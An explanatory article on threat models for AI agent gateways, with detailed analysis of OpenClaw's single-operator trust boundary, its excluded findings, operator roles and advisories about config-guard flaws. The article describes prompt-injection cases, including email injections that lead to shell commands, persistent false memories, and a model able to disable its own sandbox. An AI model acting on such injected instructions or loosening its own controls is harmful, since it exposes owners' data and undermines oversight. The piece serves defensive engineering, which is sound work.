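# Threat models for AI agent gateways: stated assumptions, non-goals and the trusted operator

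## What a threat model for an agent gateway has to state

An agent gateway is software that sits between a language model and the tools the model may use, such as a shell, a mailbox or a company database. It receives requests for an AI agent, or tool calls from it, and decides what to pass on. A tool call is a structured request by the model to run a function, such as sending an email or reading a file. A language model by itself only produces text, so an agent can act in the world only when a gateway, or something doing the same job, lets a tool call through.

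A threat model is a written account of what a system protects, from whom, under which assumptions, and what it leaves out. Engineers have written them for operating systems and network protocols for decades, but they are new for agent gateways. The OpenClaw and Hermes Agent projects, which make open-source assistants, publish them, and so does Microsoft for its Agent Governance Toolkit. When a researcher reports that an assistant mailed its owner's files to an outsider, a good threat model lets the maintainers tell whether a protection failed or was never offered.

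### One request through a gateway

As an example, one person owns an assistant that can use a shell and a mailbox, and runs it on a computer with several user accounts. The owner is also the operator, meaning the person who installs, configures and is responsible for the gateway. The owner has connected the assistant to the team chat at work, so colleagues can write to it. It also reads incoming email, much of it from people the owner has never met. Giving agents this kind of email access is fairly common. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 Menlo survey which found that 36% of consumers had done so.

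Suppose the owner asks the assistant in chat to send a supplier the invoice it requested. The gateway receives the message first and checks who sent it and whether that sender may use the assistant. It then builds the model's context, the text the model reads before it responds. The context contains standing instructions, a description of each tool, the conversation so far and the new message. The model returns a tool call to search the mailbox. The gateway checks the call against its rules and, if they allow it, runs the mail tool with the owner's credentials. The mail server receives a valid login and no sign that a program made the query. The gateway adds the result, including the full text of the supplier's email, to the context. The model then proposes another call, perhaps a shell command to find the invoice, and after that a call to send the reply.

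*ToolFence* (2026), a research design for authorising tool calls, describes this loop in compact notation. At step *t* the model receives a context *h_t*, which holds the user's request and all earlier calls and results, and produces a set of proposed calls *C_t*. A trusted controller lets through a subset *E_t* ⊆ *C_t*, and only those calls reach the tools. The loop ends when the model proposes no more calls. The gateway has already checked who sent the request. It checks what the model proposes to do between *C_t* and *E_t*, before the tool runs.

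Some calls need more scrutiny than others. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) divides tools into those that retrieve data and those that act on the outside world, then divides the retrieval tools by whether outsiders can influence what they return. In the example, searching the mailbox is untrusted retrieval and sending a reply is an action. The shell can do either, depending on the command, which is one reason shell rules are so hard to write.

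### Prompt injection

The supplier's email went into the same context as the owner's request. If the email contained a line telling the assistant to forward other messages to some address, the model might propose a call to do so. This is prompt injection, in which text placed in what a model reads makes it follow someone other than its user.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by passing the field's contents separately, as data the database never executes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this fix does not work for prompt injection. A database engine handles data and instructions differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation,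 but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of one) from the tokens so far. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes the same problem in the model's architecture, where trusted instructions, emails and tool outputs all become one token sequence that the same layers of the network process.

David C therefore prefers to think of the model as a "confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a high-privilege program that someone with lower privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. On this view, the worst case of a prompt injection is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools, which for the example assistant means access to the owner's shell.

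*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections across many kinds of input, found that on average 19.6% of attacked runs ended in compromise as judged by a language model, and 15.4% as judged by a rule-based check. The GPT-5 results matter more to an owner than these averages, because GPT-5 often carried out the injected instruction as if it were a step in the job and still finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. When it did both, the owner would have seen a completed request and no sign of trouble.

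Newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own browser agent, the rate was zero across 129 scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find harder cases.

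It would be a mistake to write a threat model on the assumption that malicious instructions will soon stop being a problem and that gateways can be less strict. A test measures only the attacks its makers included, and even a 2% success rate matters when an attacker can email thousands of inboxes for free. A gateway's rule, unlike the model's resistance, applies every time to the calls it covers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on tool-using agents, concludes that operators should assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and should treat its output as code from an untrusted source.

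### The parts of the document

A threat model first has to state its assets, the things worth protecting. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for tool-using agents, lists files, credentials, the agent's stored memory, the outside services it can reach, the integrity of tool results, and audit logs. Memory and logs are easier to forget than files and credentials, but an attacker who can edit memory can change what the agent does later, and one who can edit logs can hide what it has already done.

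A threat model has to state what the adversary can do, because a label like "hackers" doesn't help anyone design a check. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) assumes an adversary who knows how the checking algorithm works, can write into documents that the agent retrieves, and can disguise the values planted there. *Agent libOS* (2026) goes further and assumes the adversary controls the model's output.

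A threat model also has to list the trusted parts, or trusted computing base, which must work correctly for the protection to hold. Calling a part "trusted" means that its failure would defeat the whole protection, not that it has proved reliable, so a short list is better than a long one. Honest lists still tend to be longer than one would like. *Agent libOS* includes the Python interpreter, the host operating system and the human operator at the moment of accepting an approval. *AGATE* (2026), a defence that tracks where data came from, includes the host components that intercept tool calls and deliver approvals, and warns that leaving the surrounding software off the list does not remove the dependence on it.

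*SoK* puts the model's weights in the trusted computing base but treats the model's output as untrusted. These positions are compatible because someone who swapped the weights could undermine the whole system, and even the genuine weights produce tool calls that nobody should run unchecked.

An assumption is a condition that the operator must make true for the stated protection to hold. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, assumes among other things that tools have only the effects they declare and that every relevant send or write passes through a point its monitor covers. A guarantee is what holds once the assumptions do. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* states one precisely enough to test: an argument that carries authority, such as a payment's recipient, executes only if the user's intent authorises its value and the value came from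 a source allowed for that role.

The last two parts are non-goals and residual risks. A non-goal is a protection that the system does not try to give. *Agentao* opens its non-goals with the statement that the runtime "does not attempt to solve all LLM safety problems", which, taken alone, gives an operator nothing to act on. The non-goals in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* include attacks on which tool the model picks and harmful text in the body of a message to an authorised destination. These are specific enough for an operator to look for a second control. A residual risk is harm that remains possible inside the system's scope even when every control works.

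Writers often confuse assumptions, guarantees, non-goals and residual risks. A fifth, closely related category is the unsupported configuration, a way of running the software that it permits but its maintainers do not support. The simplest way to tell these categories apart is to ask what happens after something goes wrong. For the example assistant, the statements might read as follows.

| Kind of statement | Example | If harm follows |
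|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | A chat user who is not on the owner's list cannot trigger a tool call | The maintainers have a vulnerability to fix |
| Assumption | Only the owner can write to the gateway's configuration file | The owner must restore the condition |
| Unsupported configuration | Opening the gateway's control port to the public internet | The owner must go back to a supported setup |
| Non-goal | Keeping the people on the owner's list apart from each other | The owner needs a different tool, or a second gateway |
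| Residual risk | A permitted reply to a permitted address repeats a falsehood from a stranger's email | The owner accepts it, limits it or watches for it |

An assumption can fail without anybody choosing it, for instance when a backup program changes the permissions on a file, whereas an unsupported configuration is one that somebody chose. A non-goal remains unprotected even when the gateway is operated perfectly, because no setting provides the missing protection. *Agenra* gives a good example of a residual risk, in which an attacker compromises a company directory, the directory returns the wrong address, and the monitor lets the message go because it correctly follows its rule that directory addresses are acceptable.

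### Three precedents

The idea of a checkpoint that checks every request is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, examined how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The hard case was a malicious user with legitimate access. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs with a list of what that user may do. The mechanism that implements it must be tamper-proof, must always be invoked, and must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

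The second requirement, now known as complete mediation, means that every tool call through a gateway must pass the check, with no other route to the tool. This fails easily. If the example assistant's gateway restricts the tool that sends email but also offers a shell that can start an ordinary mail program, the shell is a second route to the mail server, and restricting the email tool protects very little. The third requirement is hardly easier to meet. Anderson applied it to a commercial operating system of the day, found 200,000 to 300,000 instructions in the part that would have had to serve as the monitor, and concluded that nobody could certify it. A gateway with chat connectors, plugins and a web console is open to the same objection.

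Anderson also wrote that the reference monitor did not itself provide reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications or working hardware, and presupposed all four. Until then, according to the report, the Air Force had coped by clearing every user to the highest level of information on the machine, whereupon "the threat of internal penetration is eliminated by definition". Some gateway maintainers do much the same today by declaring everyone with access to be trusted. This removes insiders from the threat model, although they could still attack the gateway.

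The second precedent comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) sets out what the security section of a standard must contain. The section must describe "which attacks are out of scope (and why!)", which in-scope attacks the protocol resists, and which it remains susceptible to. It must also document the assumptions behind any method of authentication, and it should describe the residual risk to users. Giving the reason for an exclusion lets a reader check whether that reason still applies.

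Rescorla and Korver also did not allow an author to discuss only local networks, since protocols designed for closed environments often end up on the internet. The advice fits software that one person wrote for a laptop and thousands later installed on rented servers. Exclusions can also become outdated. In a later draft, Arkko and Farrell proposed additions to the 2003 guidelines and drew attention to the threats that the original had ruled out.

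The third precedent is the criteria Microsoft (2018) published for deciding whether a reported flaw in Windows gets a security update, partly to set researchers' expectations. The document defines a security boundary as a logical separation between code and data with different levels of trust. There is a boundary between two users of one machine, but not between an administrator and the kernel, the core of the operating system, because Microsoft counts administrators as part of the trusted computing base. By default, anything the document does not name as a boundary is not one.

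Microsoft treats security features, which build on boundaries, in two ways. It commits to fixing flaws in BitLocker, which encrypts the disk, much as it would fix flaws in a boundary. User Account Control, which asks for consent before a system-wide change, is a defence-in-depth feature, and a bypass of such a feature gets no security update by default. For gateways, the useful distinction is whether the project promises to fix a failure. From here on, a security boundary is a control whose failure the project treats as a vulnerability. A guardrail reduces accidents or misuse, but the project does not treat its failure as a vulnerability. Many gateways ask the owner to approve each shell command. The prompt looks the same whether it is a boundary or a guardrail, so the owner has to learn which it is from the threat model.

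When maintainers accept that a report describes a vulnerability, they normally publish an advisory that identifies the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. The advisory often includes a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier that companies can use to search their systems for the flaw. For example, CVE-2025-5071 identifies a flaw in a WordPress plugin that was running on more than 100,000 websites. The flaw let users gain privileges through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. A bypassed guardrail usually gets neither an advisory nor a CVE number, so an owner who relies on advisories will not hear of it.

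That example comes from the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), which also contains a section headed "Anti-Scope". Most of that section lists subjects the paper does not discuss: content safety, general questions of alignment, performance, legal compliance and detailed instructions for particular tools. These differ from a gateway's non-goals, which have to name attacks that the gateway does not stop.

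### Five adversaries for one assistant

A stranger who sends email has the least power, only the ability to put text where the model will read it, but that can be enough for an attack. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a single email led an assistant to store a false fact about its owner, conceal the change, and use the false fact in a later session. The whole sequence worked in 87.5% of runs against OpenClaw running in the background on GPT-5.4. The test began with the email already in the inbox, where spam filters could not stop it, so the rate in the wild must be lower. Criminals have started trying to attack assistants by email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* covers a campaign found by the security firm Barracuda, in which one message carried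 a lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox.

An alert to the owner can come too late to stop this adversary. TechRadar reports that researchers at Salt Labs got the AI agent Manus to run code contained in an email, and that Manus alerted the owner only after the code had run. The flaw has since been fixed. David C passes on a stricter rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, an assistant should not have access to the owner's shell while it reads a stranger's email, because the stranger has no right to that shell. The example assistant breaks this rule by design, as does any assistant meant to read messages and act on them.

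A malicious plugin has more power because it brings its own code. The adversary in *ToolGuardian* (2026) controls a tool's implementation, may describe the tool misleadingly, and can combine tools, for example by using one to read private files and another to send data out. A plugin's power also depends on where it runs. One that runs inside the gateway's own process can usually alter the checks, and if it can, it is part of the trusted computing base whether or not the threat model lists it.

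The model is on the list because it may be acting for someone else after an injection, or it may simply be wrong. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* explicitly covers the second case, in which the model takes a value from trustworthy material but puts it in the wrong argument, so that a payment goes to the wrong account without any attacker being involved. *Agenra* aims to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately. A gateway doesn't have to determine which of these happened if it checks the call itself, but it does if it relies on the model's explanation. *AGATE* therefore gives no weight to a model's statement that an action is safe or approved.

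Operating systems already offer some protection when the adversary is another user of the same machine. Windows treats the separation between users as a security boundary, so a second account cannot simply open the owner's files. But a gateway often listens on a local network port, and ordinary file permissions do not control who can connect to it. If the gateway accepts any connection from the same computer, the other user gets access to the assistant and, with it, the owner's credentials.

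The last case, the colleague in the team chat, is the hardest to classify. Like the malicious user in Anderson's report, the colleague has legitimate access, and can make a request without any injection. If the colleague asks for last month's salary figures from the owner's mailbox, the assistant may use the owner's login to find them. The threat model has to state whether this is a broken guarantee, a false assumption about who is in the chat, or a non-goal, because this can't be determined from the software. OpenClaw's maintainers state in writing that they treat everyone with operator access to a gateway as fully trusted.

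## OpenClaw's policy of one trust boundary per gateway

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers or on rented servers. TechTarget's *OpenClaw* describes it as a message router and execution gateway that runs around the clock and connects a language model to the owner's files, a shell and more than 50 messaging channels. It launched in November 2025, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026), and was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. The example assistant, with its shell, mailbox and team chat, could easily be an OpenClaw installation.

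### The trusted operator boundary

OpenClaw's threat model is based on a single trust boundary around each gateway, called the trusted operator boundary. Everyone with operator access is trusted, so the gateway does not protect operators from each other. In September 2026, OpenClaw's *Security trust model* described the people inside the boundary as "a single operator or a mutually trusting team".

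Anyone who logs in to the gateway, for example with its token or password, counts as an operator, whether they use the web console, the command line or another client. The maintainers also count anyone who can edit the gateway's files in `~/.openclaw`, the directory that holds its configuration, no matter how they got that access. This makes sense because someone who can rewrite the configuration can also change the login rules.

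The gateway uses a session key to match each message to its conversation and select the history to put in the model's context. OpenClaw's maintainers call the key "a routing selector, not an authorization token", whereas many web applications treat a session identifier as proof of who the user is. An operator who uses a colleague's session key to read the colleague's chat history has not gained unauthorized access, because by default any operator may read it.

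The detailed version of OpenClaw's *Security Policy*, the file in the code repository that describes what researchers should report, extends this trust to plugins, memory and nodes. Plugins run inside the gateway's process with the same operating-system privileges, so the policy places them in the trusted computing base. Memory consists of ordinary text files that the assistant searches later. The policy treats these files as the operator's own data, so anyone who can edit them is considered to have already crossed the boundary. Nodes are the phones and other computers that the owner pairs with the gateway so that it can run commands on them, and they also belong to the operator's side.

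The policy describes the model as "**not** a trusted principal" and tells readers to assume that injected text can manipulate it. The maintainers therefore want an owner to decide first who may talk to the assistant, then where it may act, and last how to limit the damage a manipulated model can do. They observe that most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked", rather than exotic exploits.

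### Why everyone who can message the agent shares its authority

A colleague who messages the assistant in the team chat does not hold the gateway's token and is not an operator in the sense above, but can still use most of the assistant's capabilities. Following one message through the gateway shows why.

The gateway checks the sender when a message arrives. On most channels, an unknown person who writes directly gets a pairing code, and the gateway ignores the message until the owner approves that person. After approval, the person's messages take the same path as the owner's. The gateway checks the resulting tool calls against the agent's tool policy, which is largely the same whoever wrote the message, although the *Security Policy* lists some tools and commands as reserved for the owner. If an approved colleague's message prompts a permitted call to the mail tool, the call runs with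 the owner's credentials. The maintainers describe this as shared "delegated tool authority".

Giving each person a separate conversation does not solve the problem. OpenClaw's documentation of May 2026 recommends separate sessions when several people write to one assistant, since by default all direct messages go into one session (the command-line setup changes this). Separate sessions keep the owner's earlier messages out of the colleague's chat, but the colleague can still ask the assistant to search the mailbox or open a file. The sessions themselves are also open to some agents. According to the September trust model, any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox (an environment that confines what a program can reach) can by default list, read and search every session on the gateway, including other people's transcripts.

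A shell further narrows the difference between a chat user and an operator. If the colleague can get the assistant to run a command under the account that owns `~/.openclaw`, the command can edit the configuration, and anyone who can edit the configuration counts as an operator. An owner who wants chat users to have less power than operators therefore has to remove or confine the shell.

### The boundary matrix

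The maintainers summarise the model in a table they call the trust boundary matrix, which is intended for sorting vulnerability reports. It lists what each control means beside a common misreading. The September 2026 version, in plainer words, is as follows.

| Control or setting | What it means | The misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway login | Authenticates callers to the gateway | Every message needs its own signature |
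| Session key | Selects a conversation | It authorises a user |
| Guardrails on prompts and content | Reduce the risk of model abuse | A prompt injection alone proves that someone bypassed the login |
| Running scripts in the assistant's browser | A capability the operator has enabled | Any way to run a script is a vulnerability |
| Shell shortcut in the local terminal interface | The operator runs a command on purpose | It is remote injection |
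| Pairing a node and sending it commands | Remote execution with operator rights | Remote control is untrusted access by default |
| Automatic node approval by network address | An opt-in policy for trusted networks | The option is a vulnerability even though it is off by default |
| Automatic node approval over SSH (a protocol for logging in to remote machines) | Enrols a node after checking its key | It is a vulnerability because it is on by default |
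| Reach of the session tools | Covers the whole gateway by default | Reading another agent's sessions breaks tenant isolation |

The matrix is useful to someone about to file a report, who can look up the control and learn that the maintainers have already heard the complaint. It is less useful to an owner who wants to know what stops an attacker, because most rows explain what a control is not. The *Security Policy* lists the sources of security boundaries, which are trust in the host and configuration, authentication, tool policy, sandboxing and approvals for shell commands.

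The best-argued entry in the trust model explains why the default of automatically approving new devices over SSH is safe. The gateway logs in to the device over SSH, reads its identity, and approves it only if the key exactly matches the pending request. Being reachable or on the same network is not enough. An attacker would already need an account belonging to the operator on a machine the operator controls. Because the entry gives its reasons, a researcher who doubts the conclusion can test each step.

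### Findings closed as no-action

Alongside the matrix, the trust model lists findings that the maintainers usually close without a fix. Some are minor, such as reports that a gateway reachable only from its own machine lacks a header telling browsers to use only encrypted connections, or reports of flaws in Discord code that the repository doesn't contain. The project has no bug bounty and no budget for paid reports, and the maintainers complain in the *Security Policy* about the "volume of AI-generated scanner findings". Four other exclusions matter much more to owners.

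The maintainers close reports of prompt injection alone, meaning injection that doesn't bypass tool policy, authentication or a sandbox. They already assume that outsiders can manipulate the model, so a report that someone did so gives them nothing to fix in the gateway. This is a reasonable way to sort reports, but it protects an owner only if those controls are in place. OpenClaw's *Security*, the index page of October 2026, describes "conservative defaults". The defaults do restrict access, since on an ordinary computer the gateway accepts only local connections and most channels hold back unknown senders. They place much looser limits on what the agent can do after a message gets through. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, sandboxing is off and shell commands run on the gateway's own machine without approval prompts. On such an installation, an email containing an injection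 can lead to a shell command without crossing any boundary the maintainers recognise.

OpenClaw's maintainers also close reports that assume hostile users on one gateway. A typical report shows that one operator can fetch another's chat history by changing an identifier. In a web service with separate customer accounts, this is a well-known flaw called an insecure direct object reference. In OpenClaw, the function was never meant to keep operators apart, so the researcher has not bypassed any check. The rule excludes malicious insiders by definition, as the Air Force did, but the maintainers at least tell the owner so and offer a remedy, which is to run a second gateway.

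Exposure to the public internet is out of scope because the maintainers built the web interface for local use and have not hardened it for anything else. For remote access, the *Security Policy* recommends an SSH tunnel or a private network service such as Tailscale, and it accepts a gateway that listens on a local network behind a login and a firewall. Placing the gateway directly on the internet is unsupported, and the project's audit command flags it. Rescorla and Korver's objection to local-only threat models applies here, and many people exposed their gateways.

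The last of the four covers options that the operator has deliberately loosened. Many of these settings have names beginning with "dangerously", such as the one that turns off device identity checks for the web console. The maintainers call them "break-glass" options, for emergencies and debugging, and reject any report whose only claim is that such an option weakens the defaults. That reasoning is sound when an operator has typed "dangerously" into a configuration file, but it does not apply to settings the operator never touched. The maintainers justify those differently. They describe running shell commands without prompts as "intentional UX", chosen for the convenience of a single trusted owner. An owner who later adds a team chat may not realise that this default assumes a single user.

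All of these exclusions exist because a report needs to show that an attack crosses a trust boundary. The detailed *Security Policy* asks researchers to tie the impact to a documented boundary, demonstrate it on a current version, and state that the attack does not depend on hostile operators sharing a gateway. Reports that omit this information may be closed as invalid.

### A boundary against the model but not between users

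Approvals for shell commands show that a control can be a boundary for one purpose and not for another. The *Security Policy* lists them among the sources of its security boundaries, directly after telling readers not to trust the model. Later it describes them as "operator guardrails to reduce accidental command execution" and says they do not separate one user from another.

Both statements can be true. Suppose the owner has turned approvals on, and a stranger's email leads the model to propose a command that uploads a folder. The gateway holds the command until the owner decides. If the model found a way to run it without a decision, the maintainers would treat that as a vulnerability, so the approval is a boundary against the model. But a second person who logs in with the same gateway token has full operator access, including the right to approve commands, and can approve their own without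 bypassing anything.

Even against the model, approvals give limited protection. OpenClaw ties each approval to the exact command, its working directory and its environment. When it can identify a single script file, it also ties the approval to a snapshot of that file. If the command or that script changes after the owner agrees, it should therefore not run. But a script can load code from other files, and the maintainers state that approvals don't account for everything an interpreter may load. They treat reports that show only this gap as out of scope, and recommend sandboxes and separate machines for strong separation.

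OpenClaw's position has been stable. An advisory of July 2026, reproduced in GitLab's *message.action forwarding could send Gateway credentials to model-supplied loopback URLs* (2026), still lists approvals among the boundaries whose crossing counts as a security issue. Hermes Agent's maintainers are stricter and do not count approvals as a boundary.

A threat model should therefore name the adversary that each control is meant to stop. Researchers can test the claim "Approvals stop the model from running commands the owner has not seen", and owners can use it. An owner can't tell from "Approvals are a security boundary" whether approvals keep out the colleague in the team chat.

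### The five adversaries under this policy

A stranger's email bypasses the sender check because its text arrives as the result of a tool call. The May documentation warns that injection can happen even when only the owner can message the assistant. As guardrails, OpenClaw wraps such text in markers that label it as external and removes the special symbols that some self-hosted models use to separate speakers' turns. The documentation also suggests letting a second agent without tools read untrusted material and pass a summary to the main one. That comes close to the rule David C passed on, because the model reading the stranger's words has no shell. Some risk remains because the summary still reaches an agent that has one.

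Memory is a weak point against this adversary. The maintainers reason that whoever edits the memory files must already be an operator. In the MemGhost experiment described earlier, the sender of the email had no access to those files, and the assistant stored the false fact. The policy thus treats the memory files as trusted even though an untrusted model can write to them. An owner can take write access away from any agent that reads outside mail, but the assistant will then remember less.

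A malicious plugin can compromise the gateway once the owner installs it, because nothing separates the two. The maintainers expect plugins to read files and run commands, so a security report must show something more, such as a plugin that loads without authentication or bypasses the owner's list of permitted plugins. By May 2026 OpenClaw scanned plugin code before installation and blocked critical findings by default, which may catch a careless attacker.

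OpenClaw restricts how the model can change the gateway's configuration. According to the May documentation, the assistant's tool for changing gateway settings can change only a narrow set, such as which model to use, and refuses to change those that govern command approval. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* calls this a "model-to-operator trust boundary" and describes a version in which it failed. The boundary holds only if the model has no other way to change the settings. An unconfined shell running under the gateway's account can bypass the tool because it can reach the same file.

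The second user of the same computer still has to log in to the gateway, because setup creates a token even when the gateway accepts only local connections. Protection then depends on keeping that token secret, since OpenClaw automatically approves the pairing of local devices. The documentation tells owners to make `~/.openclaw` readable only by their own account. If a backup program loosens those permissions, the other user can read the credentials inside and may log in as an operator. The maintainers prefer a separate machine, or at least a separate operating-system account, for each trust boundary, which keeps the other user out more reliably.

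If the colleague in the team chat is not on the owner's list and still triggers a tool call, a guarantee has failed. If the colleague is on the list and asks for last month's salary figures, the assistant may look them up, and the maintainers would call that the expected result of sharing an agent. A person who isn't on the list can't start the assistant, but their earlier messages may enter the model's context when somebody else replies to them or quotes them. OpenClaw keeps such text by default but has a setting that filters it. The maintainers treat reports of such text reaching the model as suggestions for hardening.

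### From three lines to named roles

The policy was less detailed at first. On 8 February 2026, the out-of-scope part of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* (2026) had three entries: public internet exposure, using OpenClaw in ways the documentation advises against, and "Prompt injection attacks". It gave no reasons for them, though a later paragraph explained that the web interface was for local use. The second could cover almost anything, since its meaning changed whenever somebody edited the documentation. The third seemed to put even an injection that escaped a sandbox out of scope.

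An intermediate version of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* added a fourth exclusion, for operators who share a gateway but do not trust each other. It also added a section on plugins and a list of deployment assumptions, including the rule that anyone who can edit the configuration is a trusted operator. It still excluded prompt injection outright.

The next version of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* was more than twice as long. It described a "personal assistant" with one trusted operator and possibly many agents, and recommended one user per machine. It also narrowed the third exclusion to injection "without a policy/auth/sandbox boundary bypass". A researcher who used an injected email to escape a sandbox now had a valid report, which the maintainers could have closed under the February wording.

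OpenClaw's single-operator policy always made some allowance for teams. Its documentation of 26 February 2026 already accepted an agent shared within a company, provided that all its users were inside the same trust boundary and the agent handled only business matters. The company was to give the agent a dedicated machine, operating-system user and accounts, and to keep personal accounts off it. In May the page still opened with a "single-user, personal-assistant model" and listed the company agent as an acceptable pattern.

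By 21 September, OpenClaw's documentation had changed to define the boundary as one operator "or a team whose members trust each other", and it described group chats and use by several people as supported inside that boundary. The documentation still states that a gateway does not isolate hostile users from each other. The maintainers therefore now support such a team sharing a gateway, but the new definition alone does not give its members any more protection from each other.

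A newer feature, named operator roles, could protect them somewhat. A role belongs to a person with a verified identity. It limits which agents that person may use, what they may do with other people's sessions, and which operator scopes, or categories of permission, they can hold. In September, OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* gave the number of scopes as eight. As of 30 October 2026, OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* has ten, because the maintainers added two that cover only conversations, so that a guest can chat with an agent without general access to the gateway.

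The gateway works out a person's permissions in steps. It starts with the scopes approved for their device, *D*, and adds those granted to their verified identity, *G*. A proxy in front of the gateway can cap the result at *H*, and the role caps it again at *R*. The effective permissions are

(*D* ∪ *G*) ∩ *H* ∩ *R*,

where a broad scope includes the narrower ones it implies, so a person with write access under a read-only role can still read. If the proxy sets no cap, *H* drops out. Because the role enters only through an intersection, it can take permissions away but never add any.

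A role can also require a sandbox. Each guest then gets a separate environment and workspace, even when several guests use the same agent. If the sandbox cannot start, the session fails rather than running on the gateway's machine. A guest whose role requires a sandbox cannot start a run in somebody else's unsandboxed session, even if invited. Sandboxing is a much stronger form of separation than the earlier policy's separate conversations, because it confines the shell and the file tools.

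The maintainers nonetheless call roles "collaboration guardrails", and the October page supports that label by listing what the required sandbox does not contain. One feature runs code written by the model inside the gateway's own process by default. Some external coding tools run on the gateway's machine under their own controls. A role that lets guests view other people's sessions shows them complete transcripts, including tool output. General write access still covers operations across the whole gateway. Roles also apply only to people who log in under a verified identity, so anyone who connects with the shared token or password keeps full operator access, whatever roles the owner has set up.

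The same page tells owners to close these gaps before admitting "people you do not trust with the Gateway host". The September definition hardly accounts for such people, though many colleagues are trusted enough to share an assistant but not to run commands on the server. *Identity and roles* refers to a "role boundary", while the trust model calls roles guardrails. The wording therefore leaves it unclear whether a guest who escaped a role would have found a vulnerability, which matters to owners who rely on roles.

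### One gateway per tenant

Since the intermediate policy, OpenClaw has advised people who do not trust each other to run separate gateways. OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* gives a procedure for this to anyone who hosts several tenants, meaning users or organisations that share a system but must be kept apart. Each tenant gets a "cell", a complete gateway in its own container, with its own files, credentials, chat accounts and login token. A command-line tool called Fleet, which the maintainers label experimental, creates and upgrades the cells.

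Fleet duplicates everything for each tenant because an operator's authority covers a whole gateway. A sandbox around the agent limits what an injected command can reach, but it doesn't stop one tenant's operator from using the gateway's own functions to read another tenant's sessions. When each tenant has a separate gateway, those functions can't return anyone else's data. Fleet also puts each cell on its own network, limits its memory and processor use, and removes the special system privileges that containers can otherwise hold. It does not restrict outgoing traffic, so an injected assistant in one cell can still send that tenant's data to the internet.

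This costs more than a shared service would. Tenants cannot share one chat account or one incoming message router, because the maintainers have postponed both until they design the identity checks this would need. They warn against sharing a gateway or its credentials as a substitute.

Fleet protects tenants from each other but not from whoever runs the host. That administrator can read the files in every cell and see the tokens, and the maintainers state that "resistance to a compromised host is a non-goal". They recommend ordinary hardened containers for tenants who trust the host's operator, and stronger isolation for riskier workloads, such as the gVisor or Kata Containers runtimes or small virtual machines. Hostile tenants need separate virtual machines or physical hosts, with separate administration.

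The owner in the example could keep the personal assistant on one gateway and give the team a second one, with a business mailbox and no access to private files. A colleague who asked the team's assistant for salary figures would get only what that mailbox contained. If the colleague administers the server that runs both gateways, the second gateway does not help, and the owner should move the personal gateway to another machine.

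## OpenClaw advisories in which the boundary was crossed

OpenClaw's maintainers reject many reports, but they have published hundreds of advisories about attacks that crossed a boundary they recognise. Two advisories from the spring of 2026 concern the assistant's ability to change its own gateway's settings. Another, from March, concerns an ordinary web page that could log in to a gateway on the visitor's computer.

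### The settings the guard missed

OpenClaw gives the assistant a tool for editing the gateway's configuration, so that an owner can, for example, ask in chat for a different model. Only the owner may use this tool, so a colleague's message in the team chat cannot trigger it. But the model writes the tool call, and it may have just read a stranger's email. The maintainers therefore added a guard that blocked the model from changing any setting on a protected list.

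OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists settings the guard did not protect, including the sandbox policy, the choice of active plugins, the gateway's login and encryption settings, and the rules on which network addresses it may fetch. A model following instructions injected through an email could therefore have switched off its own sandbox. The advisory was published on 25 April 2026 with a medium rating, and version 2026.4.20 fixed the flaw by protecting more settings. The fix also covered settings that an owner can override for a single agent, because protecting only the general sandbox setting would leave an agent's override unprotected.

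In version 2026.4.23, the maintainers replaced the longer list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted ones. According to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), under the longer list a manipulated model could still change settings that affected command execution, credential forwarding and the operator's own policy controls, and the changes could survive a restart. The advisory, rated high, came out on 5 May, although the fix has an April version number. The matching CVE record, OSV's *CVE-2026-45006* (2026), followed on 11 May.

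### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

Let *S* be the set of all settings and *P* the settings that an untrusted model must not change. With a forbidden list *F*, the model can change everything in *S* that is not in *F*, so the dangerous settings left open are

*P* \ *F*.

Suppose the maintainers get the list exactly right, so that *F* = *P*, and a developer then adds a feature with a new security setting. The setting belongs to *S* and *P*, but the model can change it until somebody adds it to *F*. Meanwhile, the guard is unchanged and its tests still pass. OSV's account of the high-rated flaw is that the configuration "outgrew that denylist".

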